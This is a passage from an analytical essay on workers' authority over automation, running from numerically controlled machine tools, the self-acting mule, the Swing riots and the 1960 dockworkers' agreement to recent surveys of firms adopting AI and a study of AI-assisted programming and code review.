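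Operators had real authority in one factory and almost none in the other, though the machines were much the same. This is good evidence against the stronger version of Panzieri's argument. But ownership, law, training, the town and the union's methods all differed too, so the comparison can't show which of these the operators' authority depended on. Noble also gives no figures for costs or output at the two plants. If letting operators edit programs raised costs, a state-owned arms factory could probably have borne them for longer than a private firm in a competitive market.

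The union at Lynn, Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers, was strong enough to shut the plant for twenty-eight days over N/C in 1965. GE had graded work on N/C lathes two levels below work on conventional ones, reasoning that the tape had taken over most of the skill, and the strike forced it to pay the same rate for both. But Local 201 was fighting over pay for running machines that GE had already chosen and organised as it liked, whereas the Norwegian union bargained over computer systems before managers installed them.

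### Machines that could not run themselves

Even where managers kept operators away from the program, they didn't gain the control they had expected. They had hoped that N/C would end pacing, in which workers hold output to a level they have agreed on among themselves. Machinists paced their work to avoid a cut in piece rates, to make a job last when they feared lay-offs, and to keep some time for themselves. Managers expected that with N/C the tape would set the speed, and that they could base their targets on "tape time", the time the machine took to run the program.

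Metal did not behave predictably enough for this. Worn tools and uneven castings caused as much trouble as they had on the older machines. Drills wander, and a piece that seems rigid can bend slightly in its clamps and spring back when released, so a flat cut becomes curved. The programs had faults too, and according to Noble, the first run of a program for a new part at Lynn had a better than 90 per cent chance of producing an error. Someone had to watch the cut and step in, so the machines had an override dial that let the operator slow the feed, the rate at which the metal and the tool move past each other.

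Operators who could slow a machine to save a part could also do it for their own reasons. At Brown and Sharpe, operators set the dials to 70 per cent of the programmed rate, and at TRW in Cleveland and at Cincinnati Milacron they chose 80 per cent. TRW's managers found the same setting on every shift and called it the "80 percent syndrome". They began programming the machines at 120 per cent of the rate they wanted, and managers at Brown and Sharpe went to 130 per cent. If operators kept their dials at the same settings, TRW would get 96 per cent of the intended rate and Brown and Sharpe 91 per cent. Hamilton Standard fitted switches that disconnected the dial without the operator's knowledge, so he thought he had slowed the machine when he hadn't. At Lynn, operators used a screwdriver to shift the face of the dial so that it read 100 while the machine ran more slowly.

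Managers could have locked every override, and some did. But at TRW other managers objected that operators needed the overrides to make good parts, and some programmers didn't want to be called in for every small fault. The price of the equipment also gave managers a reason not to treat operators badly. An idle N/C machine wasted far more money than an idle conventional one, and an operator who saw a $250,000 milling machine about to wreck itself could choose whether to hit the stop button. Some men at Lynn warned that if GE treated them like button-pushers, they would work like button-pushers. They stopped doing small repairs and catching faults, and the scrap piled up.

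N/C therefore gave operators some leverage even though it was meant to take control away from them, much as FIAT's assembly lines had given leverage to the mass worker. Noble collected many of these stories from managers, who may have blamed operators for stoppages caused by bad programs or faulty electronics. He grants that it's hard to say how much of the operators' intervention was due to unreliable machines. If most of it was, better machines would have left operators with less control.

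### The pilot programme at Lynn

By 1968 the N/C lathe area at GE's Lynn plant had the plant's most sophisticated equipment, but also its highest scrap rate, highest staff turnover and lowest productivity. Supervisors had tried pressure and secret pay rises for individuals who would work faster, and both had made things worse. A team of managers then studied the problem and, unusually for GE, put much of the blame on how the company had designed the jobs. Operators believed that GE saw them as "immature, irresponsible, incompetent people".

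The team proposed a pilot programme, which began that autumn with seven lathes and twenty-one volunteers on three shifts. The volunteers had no foreman, chose their own lunch breaks, overlapped their shifts by eighteen minutes to pass on information, and received a 10 per cent bonus. They helped programmers to correct faulty tapes, repaired the fixtures that hold the metal, and checked their own parts. GE refused to define their duties in advance, saying the purpose was to find out how much they could do. GE was also abolishing piecework upstairs, where workers had learned to earn more than it wanted to pay, and it hoped the bonus would make this easier for the union to accept.

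In June 1970, under pressure from the union and some of its own managers, GE let the group schedule its work, share out the jobs, do the paperwork and reject bad parts from other departments. In 1971 GE extended the programme to the rest of the N/C lathe area, about sixty people, and raised the original members' bonus to 16 per cent. Even so, the operators had less authority over the machines' programs than the Norwegians had. They could suggest corrections, but the company's training course did not cover editing or writing programs.

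The two sides later disagreed about whether the programme had worked. Austin De Groat, the manager in charge and a strong supporter, produced figures showing a net saving of $190,000 for 1970. In June 1972 R. D. Grimes, a vice-president of General Motors' assembly division, visited Lynn and reported less scrap, less reworking and no grievances, but also problems including rising absence and some abuse of the flexible lunch breaks. He thought GE had saved money but could not prove it, because nobody had recorded a proper baseline and the products had changed since. A month later GE told the union that it had found no significant fall in labour costs and no improvement in quality or in the use of the machines. Another manager put the programme's cost at $800,000 a year.

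GE measured machine use by the share of time a machine ran under tape control, so an operator who stopped the tape to save a part lowered his own score. The union complained about this and about poor scheduling, which it said had left machines short of work. But the union had no records of its own. It had asked for figures on scrap and stoppages before the programme started, and the company had said they weren't available.

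Noble believes the programme paid for itself, and he reports that output and quality fell badly once GE had restored the foremen and the old rules. That fall is weaker support than it seems, because the operators were furious at losing the programme and some were deliberately working badly in protest. Their reaction shows that they valued the programme, but not how the area would have performed if GE had never run it.

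### Why General Electric ended it

The union wanted a permanent higher rate for the job and the extension of the programme to conventional machines. GE's headquarters was worried about both. In a May 1971 memorandum to Lynn, Don Sorenson, a corporate manager of employee relations, asked about the long-term effects of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant", and whether GE was paying too much. Headquarters liked the programme even less after *The Christian Science Monitor* ran an admiring article in 1972 that raised the question of whether a whole plant could run itself.

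In March 1974 managers told the union they would end the programme. After walkouts and slowdowns, managers agreed to a further trial, but with foremen on every shift and fixed lunch breaks, which removed most of what the trial was supposed to test. They gave final notice the following February. The bonus lasted until 1979, on condition that nobody disrupted production.

GE said that the programme had missed its goals, that it could not sustain two pay rates for similar work, and that it could not manage such an operation. The union's business agent, who had been a shop steward in the programme, thought the company was losing control over its workforce. One sympathetic manager made a similar point, saying that his colleagues could never quite believe anyone else was able to manage.

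These explanations are compatible. Sorenson's memorandum is the best evidence that GE cared about authority for its own sake, since he wrote it at the time and did not expect the union to read it. But he also worried about money, and a 16 per cent bonus would have been expensive if it had spread through a company of GE's size. Noble goes further and concludes that managers knowingly gave up profitable production to keep control. Nobody can say how much profit they gave up, if any, because there are no reliable figures for costs before or during the programme. The McCormick case is clearer, because his moulding machines certainly cost him more. Air Force money may have reduced the pressure on GE to find the cheapest way of using its machines, as with the aircraft companies.

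Noble also cites a General Foods dog-food factory in Topeka, Kansas, for which better figures exist. There, teams of workers took over many decisions from managers. The economist Seymour Melman reported that this cut unit costs by 5 per cent and saved $1 million a year, but General Foods still abandoned the arrangement. *Business Week* blamed managers and specialists who had felt threatened because the workers performed almost too well.

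As with Ralph Kuhn's machinists at Ford, the employer gave workers authority and took it back when their union tried to make it permanent. The pilot programme's terms let either side withdraw at any time. A data agreement would have been harder to cancel, because a company that broke it would have had to deal with a national union and its own employers' federation.

### Who programmed elsewhere

American unions sometimes won the right to program the machines. In 1960 General Motors installed a numerically controlled drill at a Fisher Body plant in Detroit and gave the programming to an engineer outside the union. The United Auto Workers argued that toolmakers had always planned such jobs, and that a tape was only a new way of writing down the plan. In 1961 the arbitrator who settled disputes under the union's contract agreed. Considerable work went back to union members, and the company had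 to train them for it. But he ruled this way partly because the programming was simple and still done by hand, so the ruling was a poor precedent for programs that needed a large computer.

The International Association of Machinists surveyed twenty-two plants with N/C in 1969. During the Lynn dispute, the electrical workers' union had surveyed how other unions and its own branches were handling the pay question. Both unions found that pay and job grades depended mainly on the strength and skill of the local union, and very little on the machine. Unions have an interest in that conclusion. The surveys were also about pay and grading, and a union strong enough to protect a wage might still have no say over the program, as at Lynn.

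In the early 1980s, researchers from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, visited seven small metalworking shops and three large manufacturers for *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984). None of the small shops had a union. Their owners had bought numerically controlled (N/C) machines partly because they could cut complex parts and repeat them exactly. The owners also thought skilled machinists were hard to find, and they wanted firmer control of the shop so they could predict costs and delivery dates when they bid for work. Most of the planning had moved from the machinist to a programmer. Experienced machinists disliked N/C unless they had become involved in programming, while newer workers often preferred it to the older machines.

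OTA thought the work would improve if operators wrote their own programs unless there was a strong technical reason not to, and if they had more say in editing programs. It found the beginnings of each change in at least one of the seven shops, so both were feasible. It also thought that, beyond a certain point, giving operators more freedom would conflict with how owners wanted to run their businesses.

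The aircraft manufacturer in the study was unionized, but its programmers had taken over most of the decisions about how to make a part. Operators still controlled the cutting speed and the feed, and an electronic system tracked production at all sixty-six N/C machines. So a union alone doesn't explain who had access to the program. The product probably mattered too. OTA notes that some programs take hours of concentrated work away from the noise of the shop, and even Kongsberg gave the most complex parts to specialists. Size may also matter, because a shop with ten employees can hardly keep a programming department. OTA studied too few workplaces to separate the effects of size, product and union. It also chose leading users of automation and didn't count how often operators programmed.

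At least one supplier expected large and small firms to want different features. Noble found that General Numeric advertised its CNC system to small workshops as easy to program at the machine, and told managers of large firms that they could lock the operator out and send every program from a central computer. The design allowed either arrangement, but it also made it easy for employers to enforce the one they preferred. A former Rolls-Royce manager doubted that locks would keep operators out for long if the controls stayed on the shop floor.

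### Skill and authority

Much of the argument over N/C has been about skill. Harry Braverman started much of the debate with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which took from Marx the idea that capitalism steadily deskills work. Noble's early articles extended that idea to machine tools. *Automation and Skill* (Adler and Borys, 1989) later divided the research into three generations.

Paul Adler disputes this reading of Marx in *Marx, Machines, and Skill* (1990). Marx wrote in *Capital* that modern industry keeps changing its methods and so needs people who can move between different kinds of work. Braverman thought capitalism could never meet this need. Adler argues that Marx may have expected capitalism to partly meet it, with technical schools as an early sign. In Adler's reading, some employers deskill particular jobs, because they have the power to do so or because they think short-term,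 but the average level of skill rises over the long run. Adler adds that better-educated workers would be better able to organise.

The history of N/C gives his reading some support. Noble himself reports that many firms first put unskilled people on the machines, found that this produced scrap, and upgraded the job. Some kept the job's lower official grade but paid skilled men a premium to do it, presumably hoping that the skill would one day become unnecessary.

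But workers can keep their skill and lose their authority. The machinists at the aircraft company needed skill to notice trouble early, and many were bored because they had so few decisions to make. Adler recognises that automated jobs often combine long training with boredom. The loss of authority matters more for gradual disempowerment, since a highly trained person can watch a machine all day and still have no right to change what it does. The operators at Lynn and Kongsberg probably differed more in what their employers allowed them to do than in what they knew about cutting metal.

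The effects can also differ between jobs in the same plant. At the car factory that OTA visited, robots took over much of the hot, heavy work of hand welding. The workers who repaired the welding equipment gained broader and more interesting jobs, which included programming the robots. Production workers who assembled parts away from the main line could no longer set their own pace. OTA blamed the layout rather than the robots, because managers had arranged the assembly jobs one after another with very little space to store parts between them.

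## Strikes, wages and automation in other industries

Machine tools are an imperfect test of the Marxian argument because the US Air Force paid for so much of the equipment. Cotton manufacturers, farmers and shipping companies mostly spent their own money and had to worry about cheaper rivals. Their industries also had enough strikes, riots, patents and machines for economists to count, so they can study whether resistance affected technology and how often.

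### The self-acting mule

A spinning mule drew out and twisted several hundred cotton threads at once. A skilled man controlled part of every cycle on the older hand mule, and mill owners could not easily replace him when he went on strike. During a spinners' strike in 1824 and 1825, owners hired the inventor Richard Roberts to build a mule that would do this work automatically, and he patented it in 1825. Bruland found that industrial conflict had prompted an invention in three cases, including this one. MacKenzie reports that the other two cases involved machinery for printing calico and combing wool.

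*The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) plots factory spinners' wages and finds no rise before Roberts built his machine, which counts against the explanation that the owners simply found spinners too expensive. The paper also quotes the engineer William Fairbairn on a boilermakers' strike in 1837, when he "determined to do without them" and had a machine do the riveting. Fairbairn's account appeared forty years later, so MacKenzie's warning about inventors' recollections applies to it.

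The strike explains when the self-acting mule was built better than it explains why inventors wanted one. MacKenzie cites the historian Anthony Wallace, who wrote that inventors had wanted a fully automatic mule since the time of Samuel Crompton, who invented the original. Aurich and Dittmar quote an observer who said in 1836 that ingenious men had been working on mechanisation for twenty-four years, but "most eagerly" when manufacturers faced a strike or the threat of one. Even without the strike, somebody would probably have built a self-acting mule before long.

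According to Lazonick, Lancashire's spinners kept their position on the new mules partly because mill owners relied on them to keep their assistants working. Each spinner, now known as a minder, worked with assistants called piecers, who joined broken threads. Mill owners even ran mules that were slightly less automatic than they could have been, because carelessness on these mules broke all the threads at once and immediately lost money for the minder, who earned piece rates. On a more automatic mule, a careless worker could produce tangles that stayed hidden inside the wound yarn.

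So relations between people in the mill affected the form of the machine as well as its timing. This is a good example of contingent technology choice but not of workers steering technology, because employers chose the less automatic mule to make the minders more careful. Aurich and Dittmar say the self-acting mule also brought in lower-paid jobs and reduced the pay for work on the hand mule.

The minders' standard wage lists may have slowed later changes in the industry. Procter and Toms discuss the argument that, even in the 1960s, a system of industrial relations from the end of the nineteenth century still limited what cotton managers could do with new technology. They add that the lists protected employers from ruinous price wars and from workers slowing down together. Some employers got round the lists by giving spinners inferior cotton. If the argument is right, the strike hastened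 the adoption of one machine, but the settlement that followed delayed others, and employers accepted it partly because it restrained their competitors.

### Counting strikes and patents

The mule could be an exception, remembered because it makes a good story. Aurich and Dittmar test this by collecting more than 500 strike reports from *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 and comparing them with English patents in twenty-one industries. They ask whether an industry had more patents in years when the newspaper reported more strikes in it, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

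The study finds that one additional strike report is associated with 1.8 per cent more patents in the same industry. Strikes in the previous year also predict patents, but strikes in the following year do not, as we would expect if strikes led to inventions. If workers had been striking against new inventions, the patents would have come before the strikes.

In 1824 Parliament repealed the Combination Acts and made unions legal. The bill's backers in Parliament expected unions to fade away once the persecution ended, and newspapers paid the repeal little attention. Employers then faced far more union activity for reasons that had little to do with inventions, which makes the repeal a useful natural experiment. In comparisons of years within the same decade, each additional strike report in textiles was associated with about 1.8 per cent more patents before 1824 and 3.8 per cent more afterwards.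 At the later rate, ten more reports in a year would be associated with nearly 50 per cent more patents.

In other industries, the figure from the same comparison fell instead, from 4.5 per cent before 1824 to about 0.5 per cent afterwards. Aurich and Dittmar point to historians who think the old laws had mattered most in textiles, where technology was changing fastest. That may explain why textiles responded most, but not why the link almost disappeared elsewhere.

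Aurich and Dittmar's paper is still a preliminary draft, and there are other reasons to treat its results with caution. A busy year for an industry could produce more strikes, more news and more patents without any of them causing the others. Aurich and Dittmar control for output and wages and still find the link in textiles, but they have usable wage figures for only four industries, too few for the usual statistical tests to be reliable. They also count patents, and a manufacturer could leave a patented machine unused for years.

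In textiles after 1824, strikes were associated with more patents of above-average importance, as measured by later references to them, but not with more patents in the top 5 per cent. This fits the history of the mule, where the strike prompted inventors to work on a known problem. It gives less support to Tronti's larger claim that workers' struggles determine the course of capitalist development, because the most important inventions seem to have had other causes.

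After 1824, patents increasingly covered tasks done by workers who had not previously organised, and the pay of less skilled and female factory workers rose relative to that of skilled men. Strikes by skilled spinners may have encouraged the invention of machines that made other workers' labour more valuable.

### When labour becomes scarce

A strike makes labour unreliable and may also make employers expect higher wages. The end of the Bracero programme is an example of labour simply becoming scarce. Under this agreement between the United States and Mexico, nearly half a million Mexicans a year did seasonal work on American farms, until the American government ended it in 1964.

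*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) used a text search to match patents to crops, and compared crops that had lost many workers with crops that had lost few. Patenting rose sharply for the crops that had lost more workers, especially for the tasks that needed the most labour. The comparison is imperfect because crops differ in other ways, and some may have been closer to a technical solution in 1964 than others. But a sudden change in policy is much better evidence than a gradual rise in wages, which better machines might have caused.

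San also looked at farm values and concluded that farm owners were worse off, despite the new technology. The owners would have preferred to keep the cheap workers. This counts against the idea that farmers would have mechanised at about that time anyway because machines were better. Cheap labour had been delaying mechanisation, as it had when immigrant women sewed for American clothing manufacturers.

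Supporters of ending the programme had hoped that American farm workers would benefit. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel tested this by comparing states that had employed many braceros with states that had employed few. According to a summary relayed in Isegoria's blog post *What happened when the U.S. got rid of guest workers?*, farmers automated, changed crops or produced less instead of hiring more Americans at higher wages. Statewide averages could hide local gains, but there is no sign of the general rise in farm wages that the policy was supposed to bring.

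Governments, not strikers, created this shortage, so the case is more about the price of labour than about workers' power. It still matters for a union that relies mainly on making its members scarce or expensive, because employers can respond in more than one way, and hiring the same people on better terms may be the option they like least.

### Strong labour institutions and robots

More recent research tends to support the same conclusion. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues identified automation inventions among machinery patents and estimated the wages each inventing firm's customers paid, based on the countries where the firm did business. A 1 per cent rise in the wages of low-skilled workers was associated with roughly 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents, but not with more patents for other machinery. They also studied the Hartz reforms of the early 2000s, which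 made the German labour market less favourable to low-paid workers. Foreign firms with more business in Germany then produced relatively fewer automation inventions.

The response is large, but wages rise for many reasons, and a wage increase won by a union may have different effects from one caused by a shortage. Giorgio Presidente comes closer to operaismo's question. He found that countries with more worker-friendly labour institutions used more industrial robots, above all in industries where firms had invested heavily in plant they could not resell. A stoppage in these industries is especially expensive for the employer, which gives workers more leverage. Presidente argues that employers buy robots partly to keep workers from using that leverage to claim a larger share of the profits.

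The argument resembles Panzieri's. It is hard to prove by comparing countries, because those with strong labour institutions often have older populations, higher wages and large car industries, all of which encourage firms to use robots. The difference between industries helps, since a country's age structure should not matter more in industries where plant is hard to resell, but it doesn't remove the problem.

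Using a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that those where employees had formal representation, such as a works council, were more likely to use robots and also more likely to use software to analyse data. The software result is the most relevant to AI. Works councils evidently don't keep such technology out, but the survey mostly shows correlation. Two possible explanations have opposite implications for workers. Representatives may make new technology easier to introduce by negotiating over training and job security, or employers may automate because represented workers cost more.

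Fairly good evidence supports operaismo's claim that workers' strength helps to cause automation, but it also weakens the hope that resistance will slow automation down. In Lancashire in 1825, and perhaps in car factories more recently, employers automated sooner because their workers could hurt their business. People who fear disempowerment by AI could bring it about sooner if they fought it only by making human labour more expensive or less reliable.

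The statistics are much less informative about steering, because a count of robots doesn't distinguish those that operators may program from those they are forbidden to touch. The factories Noble studied at Lynn and Kongsberg would have looked almost identical in a survey that recorded only whether they used CNC machines. So these findings don't contradict the evidence that Norwegian workers gained authority over their machines.

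### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers had almost no unions in 1830, but they attacked machines on a larger scale than the cotton spinners ever did. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. In the Swing riots, named after the fictitious Captain Swing, labourers burned barns, confronted officials and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

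Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether threshing machines caused the unrest. A bad harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium had also contributed to it. They compiled data on 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to identify which ones had the machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a known machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

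Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the simple comparison could be misleading. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer than others before then. If soil affected riots only through the machines, the machines must have caused the difference in riots.

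By this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which is implausibly many when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had one advertised. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. The finding that machines led to more riots is more trustworthy than the estimate of how many, but it too depends on wheat-growing parishes not having had some other grievance that winter.

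This research shows that machines can cause unrest, as Jedlička expects AI to do, but it doesn't show that unrest affects the use of machines. Voth and Caprettini reported such an effect in an earlier version of the work, the discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines*. They found that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. If that is right, the riots are the clearest case in these statistical studies of resistance slowing technology. But the published article doesn't repeat the finding, so it isn't safe to rely on it.

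The riots may have delayed the machines, but the army put down the rising and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Any delay would also have been regional, so farmers without the machines would have competed with farmers elsewhere who had them. A farmer who threshes by hand for fear of arson loses money to these competitors, but he keeps his land and may well stay in business for a long time. A software company that goes without a technology its competitors use could lose its customers much faster.

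The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as it was further away, probably because displaced labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep. If AI leaves displaced workers with few other jobs, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, it may provoke more unrest than earlier machines did. But workers with few other jobs to turn to may also have little power to make their employers listen.

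New technology can also make workers bolder. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo studied the spread of electricity in early twentieth-century Sweden, using the fact that places near hydroelectric plants got it sooner for reasons unrelated to their earlier history. Strikes increased after electricity arrived, mostly to demand improvements rather than resist cuts, and workers struck most often in industries where demand for labour was growing. Electricity seems to have given them leverage. The Swedish case is also a reason to interpret correlations between strikes and technology carefully, because new machines may have caused the strikes.

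### The dockworkers' agreement of 1960

West Coast dockworkers in the United States could effectively slow mechanisation until 1960, when they gave up that power in return for payment. After a general strike in San Francisco in 1934 and the founding of their own union in 1937, they controlled much of how they worked. They struck repeatedly to limit each load on a ship's sling to 2,100 pounds. In *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a critical local history, Carlsson describes eight-man crews in which four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

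By the late 1950s Harry Bridges, president of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, thought the union could not resist machinery forever. Shippers wanted lower costs and were beginning to pack goods into containers. In 1957 a union inquiry concluded that the union could accept labour-saving machines in return for protection for its members, and in 1960 the union reached an agreement with the employers' association.

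The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, introduce labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. Employers had to discuss the number of workers for a new method with the union, but if the two sides disagreed, the employers' number applied until an arbitrator decided. The old limit on sling loads still applied only where dockworkers did the job in the old way. The agreement banned "speed-up", but defined it as an excessive burden on an individual worker, so employers could still increase output with machines.

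In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for pensions and other benefits, and guaranteed dockworkers a certain number of hours' pay a week if the new methods reduced their work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade, and it applied only to men who were already fully registered. Dockworkers also kept the sole right to do certain jobs on the dock, such as sorting cargo and building loads, though employers could decide that those jobs were unnecessary.

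The union gave up some of its leverage too. If its members stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day, almost exactly one day's share of the $5 million. A coastwide stoppage of this kind could therefore cost the fund about as much as employers would have paid in during that time.

Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966. If so, the $29 million fund came to about a seventh of what employers saved, although dockworkers also won wage increases. More than a third of members voted against the deal, and younger men were especially critical. Older men could retire early with a payment of $7,920, but younger men would have to spend their careers on docks with fewer jobs.

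The first few years were prosperous. The Vietnam War kept the port busy, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million left over, most of which the union paid out in bonuses of $1,200. The next contract dropped the guarantee of weekly pay, just as employers were investing in the machinery that would make that guarantee valuable. According to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, containers cut the dock labour needed for a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. In 1971 and 1972 the union held the longest strike in the coast's history, partly over employers' use of permanent crane operators, and accepted much the same terms it had been offered at the start.

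Carlsson blames the agreement for the decline of San Francisco's port, but by his own account the port lacked the space and railways that containers needed, while Oakland, across the bay, had both. If a union had kept containers out of one port, the ships would have gone to another. The agreement avoided this problem by covering the whole coast, but the union used its coast-wide strength to obtain money and job security instead of a say in how the machines were designed.

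The dockers who still have jobs are still well paid. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights* gives average earnings of $243,000 for full-time registered workers in 2024. The association represents employers and likes to advertise how well they pay, but even a much lower figure would show that mechanisation need not impoverish the workers who remain. They still have leverage because ships cannot unload without them, and each now handles far more cargo than a docker did in 1960. Eric Hoffer, a writer who was working on the docks when the union voted, objected on behalf of the people who would never get such a job. He said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions inherited from an earlier one.

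## AI at work now: why firms adopt it and where workers have changed the terms

If competition compels firms to adopt AI, firms that hold back should be losing customers to those that adopt it. There is little good evidence yet on whether this is happening. There is much more evidence on the reasons managers give for adopting AI, because several organisations, some of which sell AI or advice about it, surveyed thousands of executives in 2025 and 2026.

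### Fear of falling behind

*AI Adoption Research* was a telephone survey of 3,500 private firms with at least five employees, conducted between February and May 2025 for the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT wants firms to adopt AI but has no product to sell them. Of the firms surveyed, 16 per cent were using AI, and 80 per cent neither used it nor planned to. Among those using, planning or considering AI, the most common main reason was efficiency or productivity, given by 65 per cent, while 12 per cent mentioned getting ahead of competitors or keeping up with them.

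These answers don't rule out competition as the underlying cause. In Marx's example of the twelve-penny article, an employer who copies his rivals' method would also say he wanted to be more efficient. In longer interviews with 100 of the firms, many adopters gave staying competitive as their primary reason, and one large company called AI "imperative to survival". But these adopters tended to believe that most other businesses already used AI, when only about one in six did. At least some of the pressure they felt came from a mistaken view of their rivals, which supports Fisher and Severini's argument that belief in AI's importance itself creates pressure.

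Adoption is far from universal. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 18 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees were using large language models in June 2026. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32 per cent, because large firms adopt sooner. Most firms are evidently surviving without AI for now, though many may have no rival that uses it well.

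Executives of large companies report more pressure. For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. It asked the chief executives which of several statements best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. In Britain 26 per cent chose being "pressured to act or risk falling behind", compared with 23 per cent in the United States and only 3 per cent in India, where 76 per cent said they were confident that AI would pay off. Indian firms seem unlikely to face so much less competition than British ones. The chief executives could choose only one answer, and those who think AI will pay off may also be under pressure from rivals. These figures therefore probably reflect optimism about AI as much as the strength of competition.

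Only 6 per cent of the companies planned to cut back if AI failed to produce the financial results they wanted within a year. On average, they expected to spend about 1.7 per cent of their revenue on AI in 2026. A profitable company can afford to waste that much for several years, so their willingness to continue does not show that they are compelled to.

IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) has the clearest evidence that firms buy technology before they know what it will do for them. Of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, 64 per cent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. They also said only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. The question about falling behind covered technology in general, not just AI. IBM also sells AI systems, and its vice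 chairman wrote in the foreword that leaders who aren't using AI have made "a conscious business decision not to compete", so the company is helping to create the fear of falling behind that it measured.

Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from company boards. The consultancy BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members for *Split Decisions* (2026), and 61 per cent of the chief executives said their boards were rushing AI. Board members who were less sure of their knowledge of AI were more likely to think the company was moving too slowly. In BCG's earlier survey, half of the chief executives believed their job depended on getting AI right. Hale's *'CEOs are staking their jobs on AI'* reports a survey of 900 chief executives for Dataiku, which sells AI software, in which about three-quarters faced pressure from the board to show a return. A board can dismiss a chief executive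 long before a rival takes any of the company's customers. Boards are acting on a forecast of what rivals will do, though that forecast may be right.

So far the measured gains have been small. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms made shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions, and invested little in equipment.

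If early adopters had gained a large cost advantage by the beginning of 2026, more of these executives would have noticed. A firm that mostly buys subscriptions can also wait and buy a better one next year, so moving first matters less than it did for a manufacturer choosing a machine that would last for decades. The surveys may soon be out of date, though, because AI agents have improved quickly and firms take time to learn how to use them.

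### Workers who refuse

Fewer surveys measure whether workers refuse to use AI, and those that do are worse. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, published a survey of 1,600 American knowledge workers in 2025, half of them executives. Among the other half, 31 per cent admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. Writer counted refusing to use the tools as sabotage, so the figure is better evidence of reluctance than of deliberate damage. By contrast, according to Hale, the Dataiku survey found that impatient employees were using AI tools their employers hadn't approved. The DSIT survey could not measure unapproved use, because its interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology. Its list of barriers to adoption also left out opposition from staff, so although it is the largest of these surveys, it can't show how often workers kept AI out.

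A worker who refuses alone is easy to punish. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. Machinists who turned their dials down to 80 per cent were protected because workers on every shift did it, and managers could not easily replace them all.

### A firm that ordered its programmers to double their output

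He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The officer chose to measure productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer completed in a month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use.

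The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order came, but it rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and continued to rise as they used it more.

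To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He et al. compared developers who had started using it with coworkers whose use had not changed over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at April 2026 levels of use. The study was not randomized, and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

Developers don't seem to have inflated the count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the company's newer programs, the gain averaged about 44 per cent after adoption. In programs begun before 2022 it was about 12 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

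Of the 564 developers with enough data to analyse, 113 never used either of the company's main AI tools. They may not all have refused, since the records begin in 2024 and some developers may have left before the company introduced the tools.

The company changed how it reviewed code to keep up with pull requests, which had roughly tripled since early 2025 while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. On these figures, people reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

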